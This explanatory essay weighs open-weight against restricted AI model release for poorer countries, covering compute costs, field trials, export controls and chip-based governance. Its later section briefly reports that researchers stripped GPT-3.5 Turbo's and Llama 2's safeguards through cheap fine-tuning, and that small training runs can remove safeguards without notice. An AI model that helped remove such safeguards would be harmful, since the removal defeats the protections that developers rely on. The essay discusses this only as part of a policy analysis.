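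Hacking may be an especially hard skill to remove by filtering training data. Network defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, and a model that writes and corrects code well has already learned much of what either needs. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem. Filtering has worked better in biology, where several teams greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous topics, although one attempt on gpt-oss had little effect.

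Even so, Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning as safeguards that developers add later. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it threw out many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues note that the many languages on the internet make accurate filtering harder. A filter that worked poorly in Hausa could miss dangerous text or discard some of the little Hausa text in the training data.

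### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer can show it to be, rather than on a single choice between open and closed.

AI safety institutes would lead in setting risk thresholds and designing tests, together with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. The tests would measure what a model can do in specific threat scenarios. *Beyond the Binary* recommends AISI's "safety case" approach, in which a developer makes precise claims about safety and supports each with evidence and argument. Developers would apply the standards before release, and governments would turn them into policy. The table shows what would follow.

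| Type of model or use | Who gets access | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Most models, below the risk thresholds | Anyone | Download, run and modify the model |
| Above a threshold, with clear scientific benefits | Researchers who pass checks | Download the weights under security rules |
| Research that does not require the weights | Users of a controlled environment, or sandbox | Experiment with the model on someone else's system |
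| Too dangerous for any open tier | Very few people | Depends on the developer and government |

Özcan and colleagues admit that the option in the last row would leave "most of the world without access" to some models. They think it may still be the safest course, especially if many governments agree to it.

The approach in the second row, vetted download, is borrowed from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to trusted researchers. A lecturer in Dhaka would have to meet the same security standards as one in Boston, probably with less help from her university. Weights released this way can also leak. Meta gave the first LLaMA weights only to people it had approved, but the weights were on a public file-sharing network a week later (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, *Democratising AI*, 2023).

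Sandboxes avoid that problem but need a reliable connection. Casper and colleagues discuss another option that also needs one, in which part of the model runs on the user's machine and part on the developer's server. The two parts have to exchange data at every step, which slows the model down and would suit a rural clinic badly. Developers could instead publish an encrypted model that works only with their cooperation, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and the smaller Sunflower model has 14 billion.

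### Sharing the benefits without the weights

Advocates of restriction also argue that poorer countries can share in AI's benefits without holding the weights. Seger and colleagues point out that "democratising AI" can mean widening its use, its development, its profits or its governance, and that these goals sometimes conflict. Their main example is an AI system for discovering drugs, which someone could also use to find new toxins. A few authorized people could run it in a controlled setting, and everyone could have the medicines it helped discover.

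A similar approach could widen the use of general models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would pool money from member states and development programmes, obtain systems from leading laboratories and distribute them to underserved countries. It cites vaccination programmes, which negotiate bulk contracts with drug companies. Such a body might pay for a health ministry's API access or arrange for university researchers to get deeper access than companies normally allow.

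Subsidized access would suit a ministry that only wants a working chatbot. It would do less for Sunbird AI unless the agreement also covered fine-tuning. It would also leave the supplier in control, so its value depends on whether closed access is dependable.

Widening development requires compute as well as access to models. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres with an explicit duty to serve developing countries, with development banks and donors helping to cover the cost. Independent reviewers would check who qualified. The centres would also help teams adapt open-weight models, so people on both sides of the dispute could support them. But help with compute may come with conditions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports wider access for the Global South, but observes that policymakers might reasonably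 prefer to keep AI compute in countries with strong state capacity, to prevent misuse. Many of the countries that most need help lack that capacity.

Proposals to share profits are further off. Seger and colleagues describe the Windfall Clause, under which companies would bind themselves to donate part of their profits once these exceeded a large share of world output, such as 1%. That is roughly a trillion dollars a year, several times the highest annual profit any company has made. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) discusses a related idea, a Windfall Trust that would hold a percentage of the returns from advanced AI for everyone alive.

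For Seger and colleagues, the deciding factor is governance. If the people affected by a technology could choose, they might restrict it, and the restriction would be democratic. This argument works for the Global South only if its governments have a real say in the decision. Abungu, Malonza and Adan think those governments could have one, because their positions on climate change and on patents and public health influenced international rules. In 2023 they asked what would happen if the same countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. By the Delhi summit of 2026, open source was central to that debate.

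## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

### Can poorer users run what they download?

In February 2025 the Washington think tank Brookings published an essay titled *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* It concluded that open access is largely not an equalizer, partly because most African researchers lack the hardware to use the models that developers share. The essay counts API access and staged releases as "open access" too, so it is not an argument against open weights in particular.

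*Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024) analysed how 11,000 members of Zindi, a network of African data scientists, got their computing power. One per cent had GPUs at work, and 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service that limits GPU use. Tsado and Lee want donors to pay for more GPUs in Africa. Their figures cover individuals and do not show what a bank or a ministry can afford.

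The essay's price figures are too low. It puts the cost of an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, at 22% of annual GDP per person in South Africa, 69% in Senegal and 75% in Kenya. Kenya's GDP per person is roughly $2,000, so the 75% figure implies a price of about $1,500. But Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA A100 GPU Price in 2026* (2026) lists new A100s at $7,000 to $15,000, even after a large fall in price.

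The percentages come from a study for AI4D, a programme that supports African AI research. AI4D's summary, *AI in Africa* (2024), makes only the general point that computing costs about the same everywhere but far more relative to African incomes. *AI for Africa* (2024), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, repeats the South African and Kenyan percentages for "a GPU" without naming a model. It adds that the Kenyan figure is 31 times the figure for high-income countries, which would put the latter at about 2.4% of GDP per person, or roughly $1,200. Both calculations suggest that the GPU was a good gaming card. An A100 would cost between 3.5 and 7.5 times Kenya's GDP per person, so the essay understates how hard it is to buy one.

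The essay overstates the cost of renting an A100. Tsado and Lee, whom it follows, write that $1,000 a month pays for about two hours a day on one, which is $17 an hour. Elsewhere they assume $5,000 a month for five hours a day, or $33 an hour. Amazon originally charged $32.77 an hour for a machine with eight A100s, according to TechRadar's *AWS unveils new Nvidia-powered GPU cloud instances*, so Tsado and Lee may have used the price of eight chips for one. Amazon then cut its A100 rates by a third in June 2025 (Yun, 2025, *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances*). By March 2026 Jarvislabs, which itself rents out GPUs, put the market range for a single A100 at $1.49 to $3.43 an hour. At those rates $1,000 a month pays for ten to twenty-two hours a day.

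allAfrica reports that renting an H100, the A100's successor, cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa in May 2026, against a global average of $7.32. Developers can rent from abroad instead, and the World Bank calls computing power "highly tradable across borders". But GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* notes that currency restrictions make foreign cloud services hard to pay for in countries such as Ethiopia. Still, Sunflower's main training run took only 64 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $900 at the African price. The 4% of Zindi members who pay for cloud GPUs could probably afford that, while most of the others would need a grant or an employer to cover it.

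Whether a computer can run a finished model depends mainly on its memory. To save space, developers often store each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 GB. The table applies the same calculation to other sizes. Real systems need some extra memory.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORENA | 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | A phone |
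| A typical small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Sunflower, larger version | 32 billion | 16 GB | A powerful laptop or one data-centre GPU |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | At least eighteen GPUs with 80 GB each |

A model that fits on a laptop may still run slowly. In a test that Gomes cites, a 1.5-billion-weight model running without a GPU produced about ten tokens, or word fragments, per second. Across the models tested, GPUs were on average twelve times as fast. The speed without a GPU is good enough for a short answer about a crop disease, but not for an agent that has to read a thousand pages of case files.

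Most of the models that a teacher or farmer can run alone therefore do not worry security researchers. A criminal with a laptop faces the same memory limit. A compromise could keep small models open and restrict only the largest.

Local hosting companies complicate that compromise. Eighteen A100s would cost $126,000 to $270,000 to buy at Jarvislabs' prices, or $27 to $62 an hour to rent. A single clinic could not justify the expense, but a company could serve Kimi K3 to hundreds of clinics from one set of chips. Citizen Digital's *Kenya unveils region’s first GPU-Powered AI infrastructure* (2025) describes one such host, a facility where businesses and public bodies can train and run models without sending sensitive data abroad. The Rockefeller Foundation is working with another, Cassava, which rents out GPUs from its own African data centres. If developers stopped publishing the largest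 weights, these hosts would lose their best products. Well-funded criminals can also rent chips, so the hardware barrier does not exclude them.

A country can host a very large open model without building a very large data centre, so electricity limits hosting less than one might expect. allAfrica puts the draw of a training GPU at around 1,200 watts, so eighteen of them would need about 22 kilowatts, plus cooling. A planned data centre in Kenya, backed by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, failed partly over power, but it was to start at 100 megawatts and grow to a gigawatt in a country that produces about 3,000 megawatts.

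A size limit would also become outdated. Gomes points to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, which in February 2026 included small models with compressed versions meant to run on people's own machines. If small models keep improving, some abilities that now require eighteen GPUs will eventually require only one. Regulators would have to keep testing what small models can do instead of relying on the number of weights.

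### Do the benefits require open weights?

Several field trials in Africa have tested AI tools built on closed models. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checked their decisions during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians looked for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study did not establish that patients recovered better. OpenAI took part in the research.

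*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial run for the World Bank in Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students practised English for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, which used GPT-4. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with students outside the programme. The programme also gave them extra lessons, so the chatbot may not account for the whole gain.

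In a third trial, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4-based business adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser made no difference to business performance on average. Businesses that were already doing well improved, while weaker ones did worse.

In these trials, paid access to a foreign company's models was enough to help clinicians in Nairobi and students in Nigeria. This supports the argument that poorer countries can share in AI's benefits without holding the weights.

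None of the trials compared open and closed models, so they do not show that closed models work better. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old, and the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. Penda could probably build a similar tool on an open model now, though it would have to test the new tool for different mistakes.

The trials also took place where open weights matter least, among participants who had internet connections and worked largely in English. The evidence is thinner for the offline, confidential and local-language uses where advocates expect open weights to help most. Sunflower's published results measure translation and knowledge, and better translation does not necessarily improve a farmer's harvest. A trial that gave some villages Sunflower and others a closed model would be more informative than another benchmark.

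### Which kind of access is more dependable?

A tool like Penda's works only while the model's supplier can keep serving it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers who had built on those models had to use something else for nineteen days, while anyone running downloaded weights could have carried on.

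The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an earlier American rule issued in January 2025, restricted published weights less than the Brookings essay implies. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Eighteen close allies were exempt, none of them African, and Brookings warned that African countries might lose access to American weights. But the rule did not cover published weights, so it would mainly have affected where companies could keep the weights of closed models, such as on a server in Nairobi. It also capped the computing power that many countries could import, which would have made open models harder to run. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

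Policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026. If a ban stopped Google from publishing the next Gemma, Sunbird AI would have to keep using an ageing model or go back to a Chinese one.

China may also restrict what its companies release. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to the Reuters report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. It does not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, or technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licensing, which suggests that some future releases would still need permission.

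Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the strictest part of the draft, a proposed export ban, would apply only to the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. A general-purpose Qwen model for translation would probably not fall under the ban. But Reuters had reported in July that officials were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

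Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) gives the commerce ministry's reasons for the proposal, including the risk that people will use AI to write malicious code and attack critical systems. Western advocates of staged release share this worry. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry had apparently not issued final rules by early December. Exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the draft appeared.

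The American order interrupted hosted access but did not affect downloaded models. The Chinese draft would control some future transfers of models but not hosted access. Neither affects copies that people already have, so downloaded weights are more dependable for a service that can keep using the same model for years, such as translating crop advice. They are less useful to a bank's security team, which needs new models as attackers get them.

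The supply of new weights also depends on companies that can change their minds. The Brookings essay notes that OpenAI and the French company Mistral both retreated from earlier commitments to openness. A tiered system of vetted access would need a fair way to decide which researchers to trust. Sienka Dounia, an African AI safety researcher, told the essay's author that he met scepticism when he asked developers for access to models.

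### Does restriction reduce risk or move it?

Gomes argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative moves risk to places where nobody can see it. He expects people to turn to unofficial tools, foreign clouds and suppliers outside Western regulation. He accepts that restrictions can reduce some risks from extreme capabilities, and he does not claim that they always backfire.

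Much of his evidence concerns things other than weights, such as chip smuggling. In December 2025 US authorities announced that they had shut down a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which would be about 4,000 chips at $40,000 each, the top price GSMA gives. The case proves that some buyers evade chip controls, but not that the controls failed, because buyers might have obtained many more chips if they could have bought them legally.

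Gomes also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Those employees broke a company rule by using a service that was available to everyone else. People who wanted a model's weights would have no such easy alternative if the developer never published them. The growth of Hugging Face to more than two million public models doesn't settle the matter either, since it happened while developers were free to publish.

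The spread of Chinese models is better evidence for Gomes. A restriction by one country mostly changes whose model people use, as long as another country offers one that is nearly as good.

A joint restriction by the United States and China might work differently. Gomes compares weights to encryption software, which the United States failed to contain in the 1990s because people could copy the code. Weights are as easy to copy but much harder to create, because only a small number of companies can train a leading model, whereas a few skilled programmers could write strong encryption. If both governments stopped new releases, most people would be left with older weights and whatever leaked. The two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, but they are still far from agreeing to such a restriction.

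Gomes adds that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. They did the same to Meta's Llama 2. Of the two companies, only OpenAI could then fix the problem for every user.

He proposes instead putting the controls in the chips. A sealed module in each new AI chip would enforce agreed rules and prove compliance without revealing the owner's data. He suggests starting with three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs, the most capable models would run only on registered installations, and chips would have to confirm compliance at regular intervals or lose some of their abilities. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would check the records and investigate anything suspicious.

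Inspectors can count chips, which makes this more practical than tracking copies of a file. It would also work best for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, which are too big to run on a laptop. But the rule on training records would not cover the small training runs that remove a model's safeguards. Gomes himself emphasizes this problem, and he criticizes the European Union's AI Act because such runs use too little computing power to reach its thresholds.

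Under the rule on registered installations, a model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, because it could run only where someone had registered it and users could not make further copies. Gomes would keep the most capable models under control by giving up much of what makes open weights attractive. Smaller models would stay open, which is close to what advocates of tiered release want.

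The module also faces practical obstacles. Existing chips, which lack it, would keep working for years. Most current systems for protected computing run on ordinary processors, which are too slow for the largest models, and the work of extending them to GPUs is unfinished. China would also have to put the modules in its own chips, or buyers who disliked the rules could buy Chinese chips instead.

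For the Global South, the hardest issue is who could switch the chips off. Gomes acknowledges that governments could use these controls to censor people or punish rivals. He would require several parties to approve any shutdown, publish tamper-evident records of every decision, and let regional bodies such as the African Union do the checking. Chips without a reliable connection could renew their licences offline. These safeguards would help only if the countries that design and make the chips agreed to share the power to shut them down. Otherwise, a health ministry that owned its hardware and held the weights would still need a foreign authority's permission to keep using them.
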